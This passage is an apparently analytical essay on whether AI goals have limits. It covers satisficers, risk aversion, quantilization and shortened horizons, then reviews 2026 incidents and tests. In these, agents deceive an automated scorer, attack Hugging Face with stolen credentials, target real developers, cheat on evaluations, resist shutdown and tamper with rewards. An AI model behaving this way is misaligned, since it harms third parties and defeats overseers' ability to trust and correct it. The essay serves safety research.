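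Everitt and colleagues' method would compare the prices the system pays with the lowest prices it can find when that is its only task. A large gap would show that the system wasn't fully using its ability to save money. But a system that stopped searching too early could have the same gap, so someone would have to examine which purchases went wrong. There might be no gap while the preferred supplier remained the cheapest.

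Internal probes could help here. If a probe showed that the system had registered a cheaper offer and bought the expensive one anyway, ignorance would be a less likely explanation. But researchers train each probe to find a particular thing, so a probe for prices would not reveal an interest in suppliers. Arghal and colleagues found the attraction to keys because they had put keys in the grids and counted how often the model went towards them.

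The most direct test is to change the prices so that the preferred supplier is no longer the cheapest, and see whether the system switches to the cheapest one. Researchers who don't suspect a particular preference can still vary many features at random, which may expose one they hadn't thought of. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features, and random tests may miss a preference that matters only in rare circumstances, such as when a purchase is large enough to save the supplier from bankruptcy.

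## What makes a goal unbounded, and do limits help?

The system that buys office supplies has a goal nobody suspects, but a known goal can also cause trouble if the system never has a reason to stop pursuing it. The goal "buy cheap paper" doesn't specify how much paper to buy, how many years ahead to plan, which markets to search, how sure to be that no better offer exists, or whether to break into a supplier's computers to find out.

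These are five separate ways for a goal to lack a limit. Each goal in the table lacks only one.

| Goal | What has no limit | Limits that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pick as many blackberries as possible from one hedge before noon | Amount | One hedge, one morning |
| Keep one lighthouse lit for as long as possible | Planning horizon | One lamp in one place |
| Delete every copy of a photograph by tonight, wherever it is | Reach in the world | One photograph, one day |
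| Be as sure as possible by Friday that a letter has arrived | Certainty | One letter, one week |
| Win this evening's chess game by any method | Permitted means | One game, and a win is enough |

Permitted means work a little differently from the other four. A chess player who is willing to drug an opponent has no more reason than anyone else to continue after winning, but does have more ways to win, and some of them are much worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, and deontological if it scores the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate people. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a developer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But the system could then use methods that the developer would never have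 approved.

### A hundred paperclips

Certainty is the easiest of the five to overlook. Suppose an agent scores 1 if at least 100 paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, so it gains nothing from the 101st. It has made what it believes are 100 paperclips, and is 99% sure. Its expected utility, the average score weighted by probability, is 0.99. A free recheck would let it replace any missing paperclips and become 99.9% sure. This adds

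0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009

to its expected utility, so it rechecks.

Recounting the paperclips helps only because the agent can then fix a shortfall it finds. In 1,000 situations like this one, the agent would have fallen short in about ten, and the recount would let it fix nine of those.

If each further recheck catches nine-tenths of the remaining errors, the second adds 0.0009, the third 0.00009, and so on. The gains never reach zero, so the agent never stops if rechecking carries no penalty. But if each recheck carries a penalty of 0.00001 for effort, the agent does three and skips the fourth, which would add only 0.000009.

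Once the agent is 99% sure of success, further precautions can also add at most 0.01 in total to its expected utility, so it will refuse any plan whose downsides are greater than that. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has no such limit, and a large enough factory could justify almost any sacrifice.

A bounded goal is therefore easier to outweigh, but some other consideration still has to outweigh it. The effort required may not be enough, because a very capable system might find it easy to keep everyone away from its paperclips. Harm to people would count against doing so only if the agent's score included it.

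### Settling for good enough

One proposed remedy is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that is good enough. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes one that aims for an expected total of nine paperclips. It meets this target once it is 90% sure that it has built ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. The target limits both how many paperclips the agent needs to build and how sure it needs to be that it has built them, so it has no need to keep counting.

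Armstrong objects that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its target: becoming a maximiser. For any given goal, a maximiser gets at least as much expected utility as a satisficer. If the satisficer finds it hard to work out a good plan but easy to rewrite its own code, it may as well become a maximiser, which will find the best plan.

A commenter on Armstrong's post gives an example in which a satisficer can succeed only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, because nine is enough, so she expects an average of (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. As a maximiser, she would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she can meet her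 target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

Other commenters reply that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change, and Armstrong answers that it also has no reason not to. The definition of a satisficer doesn't specify which of several acceptable options the agent takes, and becoming a maximiser may be one of them, so the agent's safety depends on how it chooses among them. An agent that takes the first acceptable plan it finds might be fairly safe if it finds simple, ordinary plans first, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

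Another reply is to cap the score of each outcome at nine instead of setting a target for the average. Sally's expected score is then 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself. The cap also corrects a strange feature of the original design, which is that Armstrong's satisficer would accept a one-in-a-million chance of nine million paperclips because the expected total is nine. An agent with capped scores would consider that gamble almost worthless. But Armstrong points out that this agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, so it will keep trying to become more certain of its nine paperclips.

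Even a satisficer that never alters itself could build a maximising helper, which might carry on after the satisficer's own target was met. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem on retargetable procedures doesn't require maximisation, so it can apply to satisficers too. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a more radical approach that aims to do without a utility function. Designers of such a system would still have to specify what counts as good enough.

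### Diminishing returns

Another approach is to let the agent always want more, but less and less strongly. Consider a choice between 100 units of some resource for certain and a 1% chance of a million units. If utility is linear, meaning that every unit is worth the same, the gamble is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, and the agent takes it. Now suppose its utility is

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/100).

The certain 100 units are worth 1 − exp(−1), or about 0.63, while the gamble is worth only 0.01. The agent therefore takes the 100 units, and would prefer even two certain units to the gamble.

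This function never exceeds 1 but never stops rising, so the agent always has some reason to get more, and its goal is still unbounded in amount by the definition used here. But that reason becomes extremely weak. For an agent with 1,000 units, gaining everything else in the universe would raise the function's value by only 0.000045. A 1% risk of losing what it already has would lower the expected value by about 0.01, roughly 220 times as much. The agent therefore has little reason to conquer anything, but it still has a reason to guard what it owns, and there is no limit to how safe it wants those 1,000 units to be.

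*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AI systems to value money and computing power in roughly this way, so that even an AI with the wrong goals would prefer reliable wages to a risky rebellion. Its main example uses the same function, with x in dollars.

Suppose an AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it vast resources and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also doubts that people will keep their promises, and gives only a 51% chance that they will pay it for cooperating. The rebellion is worth at most 0.5, so the offer x has to satisfy

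0.51 × (1 − exp(−x/100)) > 0.5.

An offer of about $394 is enough, or roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. If the AI were 90% sure of being paid, $81 would be enough. Under the original assumptions, a risk-neutral AI, which values every dollar equally, would need an offer of about 98% of the universe.

The plan fails if the AI thinks it is more likely to win a rebellion than to be paid. If it gives a rebellion a 99% chance of success and payment a 98% chance, no sum is large enough, because no amount of money can be worth more than 1, the maximum utility. Forethought accepts this and hopes that earlier, weaker systems would do paid safety research before such a system exists.

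Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. The AI in the example would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 99% chance of stealing $10. If its utility levelled off ten times faster, it would steal the $10, because a small sum would satisfy it almost as well as a large one and the theft is more likely to succeed.

It is harder to tell whether wanting money in this way would change what the AI ultimately wants. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and can turn every dollar into the same number of them, can't value money with diminishing returns unless its real goal changes, it is mistaken about what money can buy, or it acts irrationally. Forethought conjectures that training would change the goal, since an ignorant or irrational AI would do badly elsewhere in training. But a system might learn to be cautious with sums of the size it meets in training and still gamble when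 the prize is as large as a planet. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of its authors was unsure whether training could make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse, especially in situations far from their training, but thought the chances were better for less advanced systems.

### Shorter planning horizons

Bengio and colleagues suggest a short planning horizon as a safeguard. Gaining power often requires sacrifices now for benefits later, so an agent that gives little weight to later outcomes has less reason to seek power.

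Suppose a system can earn one unit a day, or spend 100 days gaining power, earning nothing, and then earn k units a day forever. If each day's earnings count for 99% as much as those of the day before, gaining power first is better when k is above 0.99⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. If they count for only 90% as much, k has to be above about 38,000. Discounting like this makes gaining power less worthwhile, but a large enough k can still justify it. A strict cutoff, such as ignoring everything more than 30 days away, would rule out this plan at any value of k.

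However, neither method stops a system from gaining power quickly. A system might need only a few minutes to copy itself to another company's computers. A short horizon can also make a system more careless. A system whose goal covers only today's electricity supply has no reason to avoid overloading a transformer if the overload won't burn it out until next week.

Short horizons also conflict with Forethought's plan to pay AI systems. Forethought suggests delaying payment for work that people can't judge immediately, such as safety research. If the AI discounts money by 10% a year, a five-year delay raises the $394 offer to about $633. If the AI instead valued money half as much with each month of delay, the offer would have to be several hundred billion billion dollars, far more than all the money in the world.

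Even if a short horizon is desirable, rewarding a system for each day's work may not produce one, because goal misgeneralisation could leave the system with a longer-term goal. Customers may also want long-term plans, since projects such as building a bridge require thinking more than a day ahead.

### Choosing at random among the better plans

Quantilization limits how far a system departs from ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market but has no goal of avoiding an accidental crash.

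A quantilizer starts from a base probability distribution over plans, such as the plans human traders would make. The designer chooses a fraction q. The system ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q, and picks among them at random in proportion to those probabilities. It imitates the traders when q = 1, and picks the best plan they would ever consider as q approaches zero.

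This procedure can make a plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base behaviour. It follows that, for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base behaviour.

If human traders would choose a market-crashing plan once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose one at most once in 10,000 times. The bound is attractive because it holds for any kind of harm, so nobody has to list the possible harms in advance.

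But the bound is only useful if the base behaviour is quite safe. A one-in-a-million chance of choosing a plan is a small risk if the plan loses money, but a large one if it could kill everyone. The same factor limits the benefits. If traders would think of a brilliant plan once in a million times, the quantilizer will choose it at most once in 10,000 times.

The guarantee also weakens when the system chooses repeatedly. Suppose a system with q = 0.1 chooses ten successive actions separately. Each choice can make an action ten times as likely, so a harmful sequence of ten actions could become ten billion times as likely. The designer could avoid this by applying the method once to a complete plan, but then the system couldn't keep optimising as it learned more.

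It is also unclear how to turn the idea into a training method. A co-author of the risk-aversion proposal calls this an open problem in a reply on Forethought's newsletter.

### A wrong goal and a very capable agent

All these remedies require someone to describe what a good outcome is. Marklund and colleagues ask what happens when the description is imperfect and the agent is extremely capable. In their model, a true reward function scores every outcome between −1 and 1 according to what the designer wants. The agent receives only an imperfect proxy for this function, which the designer fixes in advance. It then learns how the world works and chooses the policy that maximises the proxy.

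One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for having few outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Its score improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

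A less capable agent would probably have been harmless, because its engineers would have rejected its changes. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe in a way that reflects this difference. They compare an agent that knows nothing, such as a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there, with a highly capable agent that pursues a goal unrelated to the true one. The second agent may rearrange the whole world to suit its goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two agents, so the useless robot is safe.

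Their main theorem concerns how much information the designer must provide to keep the agent above the threshold:

information needed ≥ (1/p) × D.

For each outcome, there is some probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. Here p is the highest of these probabilities. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and the score the agent would get by pursuing an unrelated goal, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer. Roughly, the designer has to identify a good outcome, and then many alternatives in case the first ones prove impossible. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that identifying one outcome would take terabytes of information, and that the designer would need perhaps millions or billions of alternatives.

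The conclusion depends heavily on these sizes. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and an unrelated goal gives a score of about 0.001, including the formula's allowance for variation, so that D is about 4 bits. Even if p is one in a billion, the bound is only about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a company could easily provide. For D to reach a terabyte, the score from an unrelated goal would need nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point before its first nonzero digit. The score could be that small, because an outcome in this model is a complete record of what the agent will observe and nearly all possible records are meaningless noise, but nobody has measured it.

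The theorem also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the true score of each outcome is independent of all the others, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a blackout that starts a minute later. A second theorem lets outcomes in the same cluster share a score. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, because if outcomes in a cluster are all about equally attainable, p stays just as small. This seems doubtful for a broad cluster such as "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt", because it contains countless outcomes and the agent needs to reach only one of them. Both theorems also assume that which outcomes people value is independent of which outcomes are possible.

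The agent in the model is a perfect maximiser, and the designer never corrects the proxy. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on agents that keep learning what people want as they work, which would remove the second assumption. They note that developers often stop training early and release systems that no longer change. Such systems don't explicitly maximise a reward after deployment, and it is an open question whether they behave as if they did.

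The argument also applies to an agent whose goal limits how much it wants, because such a limit doesn't correct a mistake in the goal itself. The true scores have a maximum, and the proxy can have one too. An agent that wants only 100 paperclips fits the model because it is indifferent between all the worlds that contain them, including terrible ones.

Limiting capability can help, according to a third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They consider an agent that is rewarded for a higher proxy score but penalised for straying from the harmless behaviour of an agent that knows nothing. As long as some uninformed policies may turn out better than others, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength gives better results than that harmless behaviour, however little information the designer provides. Companies already do something similar when they keep a language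 model close to an earlier version during training, or stop training early.

The theorem shows that a useful setting exists, but not how to find it. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that misspecified goals and imperfect training always leave some mismatch between what a system does and what people want. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Enough optimisation could turn the mismatch into behaviour that directly opposes people's intentions, so they call for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. They also argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which this would happen. If they are right, any such limit will need a generous safety margin, whose size developers will have to guess.

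### A capped reward that still failed

A bounded reward can also go wrong when the agent is not very capable. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small agents with three artificial needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slowly until the agent relieves it. The agent's "drive" is the sum of the squared needs, which starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the reward for each step is the amount by which the drive falls.

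This reward can never total more than the starting drive, because the drive's intermediate values always cancel. For example, if the drive goes from 0.75 to 0.5, up to 0.6 and then down to 0, the rewards are 0.25, −0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 0.75.

The agents also earned up to one point for a task in a simulated grid, where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Metoyer gave some of them an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it is a form of wireheading, or tampering with one's own reward signal. Of 80 agents with the reset action, 2 learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, the results were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20.

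The agents neglected the task even though solving it would have earned them more reward. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the first grid and found that an agent could use the reset once or twice, then solve the task and earn at least 1.46 in total. The trained agents earned about 0.7. Their choices stayed close to random, and Metoyer suggests an untested explanation. An agent acting completely at random would press the reset about 91 times in 640 steps. This would keep its needs low and earn most of the capped reward, so it would learn very little about keys and doors from the reward.

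In one set of runs, 11 of 20 agents learned the first task from the task reward alone. Adding the needs raised this to 20 of 20, but adding the reset action as well lowered it to 1 of 20. Metoyer then penalized the agents for each reset. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 learned the task, and with 0.1 all 20 did, although he had predicted that 0.1 would be too low. In a simplified version of the grid, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. As with the paperclip agent, the gain from one more action was small, so a modest penalty outweighed it.

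Metoyer used two small grid tasks and one learning algorithm. He did not vary the setting that encourages random actions, though it could matter a great deal here. His software also failed to register doors opening during the first episodes of training. The experiment is a warning about training with capped rewards, since a cap removes the incentive to abandon a task but doesn't ensure that the agent learns it. It provides little evidence about power-seeking, because the agents mostly wandered around the grid with their needs satisfied.

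## Do current systems overstep the limits of their tasks?

Capping the reward did not make Metoyer's agents do their task, and a system trained without an explicit cap may still stop when it has done enough. So researchers have to watch what a trained system does to find out whether it acts as if its goal has limits. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to book a hotel room for under €100.

Researchers can start with the simplest check, whether the agent stops once it has a room for €95. They can also check whether its effort falls as the returns fall. If the next three hours of searching would save about €20, €5 and €1 respectively, and each hour costs €2, the agent should search for two more hours and then stop. They can look for actions aimed at outcomes after the task ends, such as leaving a program running to watch hotel prices for the next year, and for actions outside the agent's authorised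 scope, such as breaking into the hotel's computers to lower the price.

An agent can fail one of these checks and still have a limited goal, like the chess player who would drug an opponent to win one game. The first check works only if the agent's task is possible. An agent that keeps attempting an impossible task has not shown that it would carry on after succeeding, and two of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved impossible tasks.

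If the agent did break into the hotel's computers, there would be at least four possible explanations, and different experiments would test them.

| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting, unbounded goal of saving money | Confirm that the agent has met the target, but leave its tools switched on | It keeps looking for savings, and does so in unrelated tasks too |
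| Strong pursuit of this one booking | The same | It stops, but may break in again when another booking proves difficult |
| A learned habit of gaming the scorer | Offer an honest way to get a cheap room as well as a way to falsify the recorded price | It often falsifies the price anyway |
| A poor instruction | State clearly that the hotel's computers are off limits | It leaves them alone |

The explanations can overlap. For instance, training could strengthen a habit of gaming scorers until it works much like a lasting goal of getting high scores.

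### Keeping a balance, and being switched off

Pihlakas and co-authors (2025) used the BioBlue benchmarks to test whether language models can keep quantities in balance. A body, for example, needs enough water but not as much as possible. Some of the models drifted into maximising the quantities instead.

If a model keeps the balance for a while and then loses it, a poor instruction is probably not the cause, because the model seems to have understood what to do. Language models tend to continue patterns in their own earlier output, so a few increases in a row might lead to further increases even if the model has developed no desire for more. Researchers could test this by restarting the model mid-run without the record of its earlier moves. If it went back to keeping the balance, the pattern would be a better explanation than a lasting goal.

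Instructions can also lead a model to pursue a single quantity. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a paper on ecological decisions, warns that models which protect living things in obvious dilemmas may still destroy them under pressure, such as a quota, a threat to decommission the model, or an order to treat one metric as the only objective. A model that obeys such an order is following a bad instruction, so its choice would be weak evidence of an unbounded goal of its own, though the model would still be dangerous in a company that gives bad instructions.

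The best-known experiments on shutdown come from Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), models worked through a series of questions, using a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later questions. They concluded that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be hard to eliminate.

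Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explain much of the effect. When a model still has questions to answer and is notified that it will be shut down, its instructions may not make clear which takes priority, so interference need not show a drive to keep running. One way to test this explanation is to tell the model that shutdown comes first. If it then lets the shutdown script run, the original result mostly reflected the ambiguity, but if it still interferes, the explanation fails.

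A second test, in which researchers announce the shutdown after the last question, would help to separate attachment to the task from a desire to keep running. A model that cares only about finishing, like Gallow's agent on its way to buy milk, would then have no reason to resist, but a model that wants to survive still would.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts that much follows from this. It argues that for twelve of the models, most of the results could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. The argument for catastrophe also needs a much stronger claim, that some leading future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. Skipping a shutdown script to answer a few more questions falls far short of that, although it does show that training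 hasn't made the models obey automatically.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest body of evidence from outside a planned experiment comes from July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The agents were supposed to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

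The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. The agents that began cheating usually had one of these tasks. They worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking the program at all, which took four hours according to a summary of the full report by Greenblatt (2026), an investigator from the safety organisation Redwood Research. The agents could then have submitted their flags and received perfect scores. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, notice how they had obtained the flags, and fail them. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the agents spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked.

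These agents continued after apparently meeting their target because they expected the scorer to reject their answers, so from their own point of view they had not yet met it. At least one agent did stop when the expected benefit of continuing became too small. It was more than 90% confident in the flag it had, thought a planned experiment on the scorer would help in at most 5% of cases, and put the risk of ruining its own task at perhaps more than 20%. It cancelled the experiment shortly before submitting. A bounded agent would do the same, as the paperclip agent did when it skipped its fourth recheck.

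Other agents acted for outcomes they would never see. Some set up automatic messages to tell the others about the scorer after their own runs had ended. Others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, including one agent that still had most of a very large budget left. One agent called its contribution "altruistic" in its reasoning. These actions are hard to explain as strong pursuit of a single task, and a habit of chasing one's own score doesn't explain them either. The agents seem to have adopted the shared aim of beating the scorer for everyone. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might account for this, but whether it did was outside the investigation's scope.

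The agents also understood their limits. The instructions said they could use only the specified weakness, and one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's computers. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack. METR describes one agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials.

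The investigators also had the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour classified by motive, and an agent could have several.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
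| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These numbers complicate Levine's statement that another AI agent, not a person, supplied the goal of hacking Hugging Face. An agent did start the search for credentials, but only a quarter of the agents in the sample cited an assignment or a division of labour. Most joined because they saw the attack as a way to pass tests that people had set.

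Gaming the scorer is therefore the best-supported explanation for the attack as a whole. It also fits the agents' interest in altering their transcripts, since in the cases METR saw, their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not a person. One of the investigators gives a personal view of the incident in a Planned Obsolescence post, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy suggests a simpler explanation, that the system may just be trying very hard to complete its task. Communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator may all be useful for that. This explanation fits much of the evidence, but not the agents who gave up their own chances.

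The agents' wish for shared credentials looks more like the gathering of resources for general use that Omohundro predicted. But almost all the agents had a specific use for the credentials, and the incident ended before it was clear whether they would have lost interest after passing. A large share of the runs stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, probably because of an outside process, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. The most informative follow-up would be to repeat the situation, tell some of the agents that the scorer had accepted their flags, and see whether they left Hugging Face alone. METR could not query the internal model, and OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and restricted access to it after the incident.

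The findings also depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading because three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR warns that the model often sided with the agents it was studying, and that the investigators might not have noticed if it had lied. The motives in the table come from this kind of analysis, and nobody had time to check them in detail.

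### Real people inside a test

Later the same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident. According to OpenAI, agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a final flag. The instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. The agents also had live internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Some of them affected real people and organisations.

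Poor instructions explain more of the behaviour here than in the Hugging Face case. According to Cyber Daily, AISI admitted that it had configured the tasks incorrectly, which left no apparent solution and pushed the models towards more transgressive ones. The testers also had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because they had not realised that models with safety training needed this instruction. A human security tester would probably not need it. In Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI acknowledges that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour, but says that it did not anticipate the severity.

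One agent's beliefs make the case harder to interpret. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a Mythos 5 agent's conclusion that the software-hosting site GitHub was "genuinely real", but the agent seems to have decided that the developers it dealt with there were part of the exercise. It may have been honestly confused, or it may have settled on the belief that allowed it to continue. Researchers could separate these possibilities by telling the agent plainly that the developers were real and had not agreed to take part, since a confused agent should then stop.

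According to IT Brief UK, AISI attributes the behaviour to the agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective and exploring routes that the operators had not expected. That is strong pursuit of a narrow task. But in a separate run, another Mythos 5 agent left its account details where agents in other runs could find them, and later left instructions for how they should coordinate. As in the Hugging Face incident, these actions helped other agents more than the agent that took them.

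Four incidents at Anthropic had a clearer cause. According to Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. An agent that believes it is in a simulation does not knowingly exceed its scope by attacking what it finds there. The false description is only a partial excuse, though, because a more careful agent might have noticed that its targets looked real. Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them, finding the same four incidents and no others as severe. This suggests that such behaviour is rare, although the search relied on a model to judge models of its own family.

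### How often do models leave their scope?

Unlike incidents, planned tests can show how often a behaviour occurs, because they include the runs in which nothing goes wrong, which nobody would otherwise investigate. In July 2026, AISI published rates of cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, where each task has clear rules and an intended solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the rates for five models.

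| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Cheating included prohibited actions as well as shortcuts and workarounds that avoided the intended path. The rates are similar enough across two companies to suggest a common cause. One possibility is training on automatically scored tasks, which many developers use and which would reward successful cheating. But a model with a strong goal of getting the flag would cheat too. Comparing easy and difficult tasks would help distinguish these explanations, because a model with a habit of gaming the scorer might take a shortcut even where the intended solution was easy, while a model whose only goal was the flag would have less reason to.

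In September, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation. AISI reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that a target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's filters for cyberattacks, and no real systems were involved.

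Astra's higher rate could reflect greater capability rather than a greater inclination to overstep, because an agent completes an attack only if it both tries and succeeds. For example, if both models tried in 40% of runs, but Sol succeeded in about one in six attempts and Astra in three out of four, the rates would be close to the ones AISI found. Separate figures for attempts and successes would show whether the models differ in propensity, capability or both, although the harm to victims depends on the completed attacks.

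By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in the company's own tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software-security company Socket, reports one test in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, or about one for every 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's cases included getting round a safeguard on a live system and using a credential it had extracted to read private messages. Despite receiving fewer flags in total, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

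Both sets of results may be accurate, because a model can learn to respect the scope of its task in the kinds of situation its developers have thought of and still overstep in others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), revised six days after publication, now acknowledges that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The revision also clarifies how a test that gives the model a tempting chance to misbehave relates to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident. The closer a test is to training, the less a good result shows about the model's behaviour in other situations. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

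According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, AISI found that Astra still pursued out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases even when the task's scope was explicit. A missing instruction did not cause the overstepping in those cases. The result doesn't distinguish between the other three explanations, since an agent pursuing only one flag could ignore a clear rule as easily as one seeking unlimited power.

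According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This reason concerns the limits on the model's methods and reach, not how long it would have continued or how much it would have tried to get. A model would fail such a test whether it took one forbidden shortcut and then stopped or never stopped at all.

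Evidence about the causes may have to come from the companies' training records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants outside investigators to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. If agents became more likely to cheat after training on tasks that rewarded cheating, a learned habit would be the most likely cause. Developers could then fix those tasks, retrain the model and see whether the cheating stopped.

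## What is self-improvement, and how far has it gone?

When developers retrain a model to stop it cheating, they increasingly use other AI models to do the work, so self-improvement is already under way to some extent. But the term covers several situations that raise different control problems.

An AI agent that writes code can edit its own harness, the software around its model, and then run the new version. Researchers have built experimental systems that do this, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. A change can take effect within minutes, without human approval unless the designers require it.

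A model can also help build its successor. For example, a Claude model may write code that Anthropic uses to train a later Claude, but this doesn't change the earlier model. The new model needs an expensive training run, and staff can test it before release.

Finally, research across a whole industry can become more automated without any system working on itself. One company's model might design a better chip, another's might clean up training data, and a university's might find a faster training method that everyone copies. The feedback loop runs through thousands of people and programs, so shutting down any one system would not stop it.

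The motives differ too. Omohundro expected a goal-seeking system to improve itself because greater ability would help with its goals. That argument applies much less to helping build a successor, which might have different goals. A system that wanted to protect its goals might deliberately do the work badly, or try to pass its goals on to the successor. Automated research in industry doesn't require the AI to have a motive, because companies already want better models.

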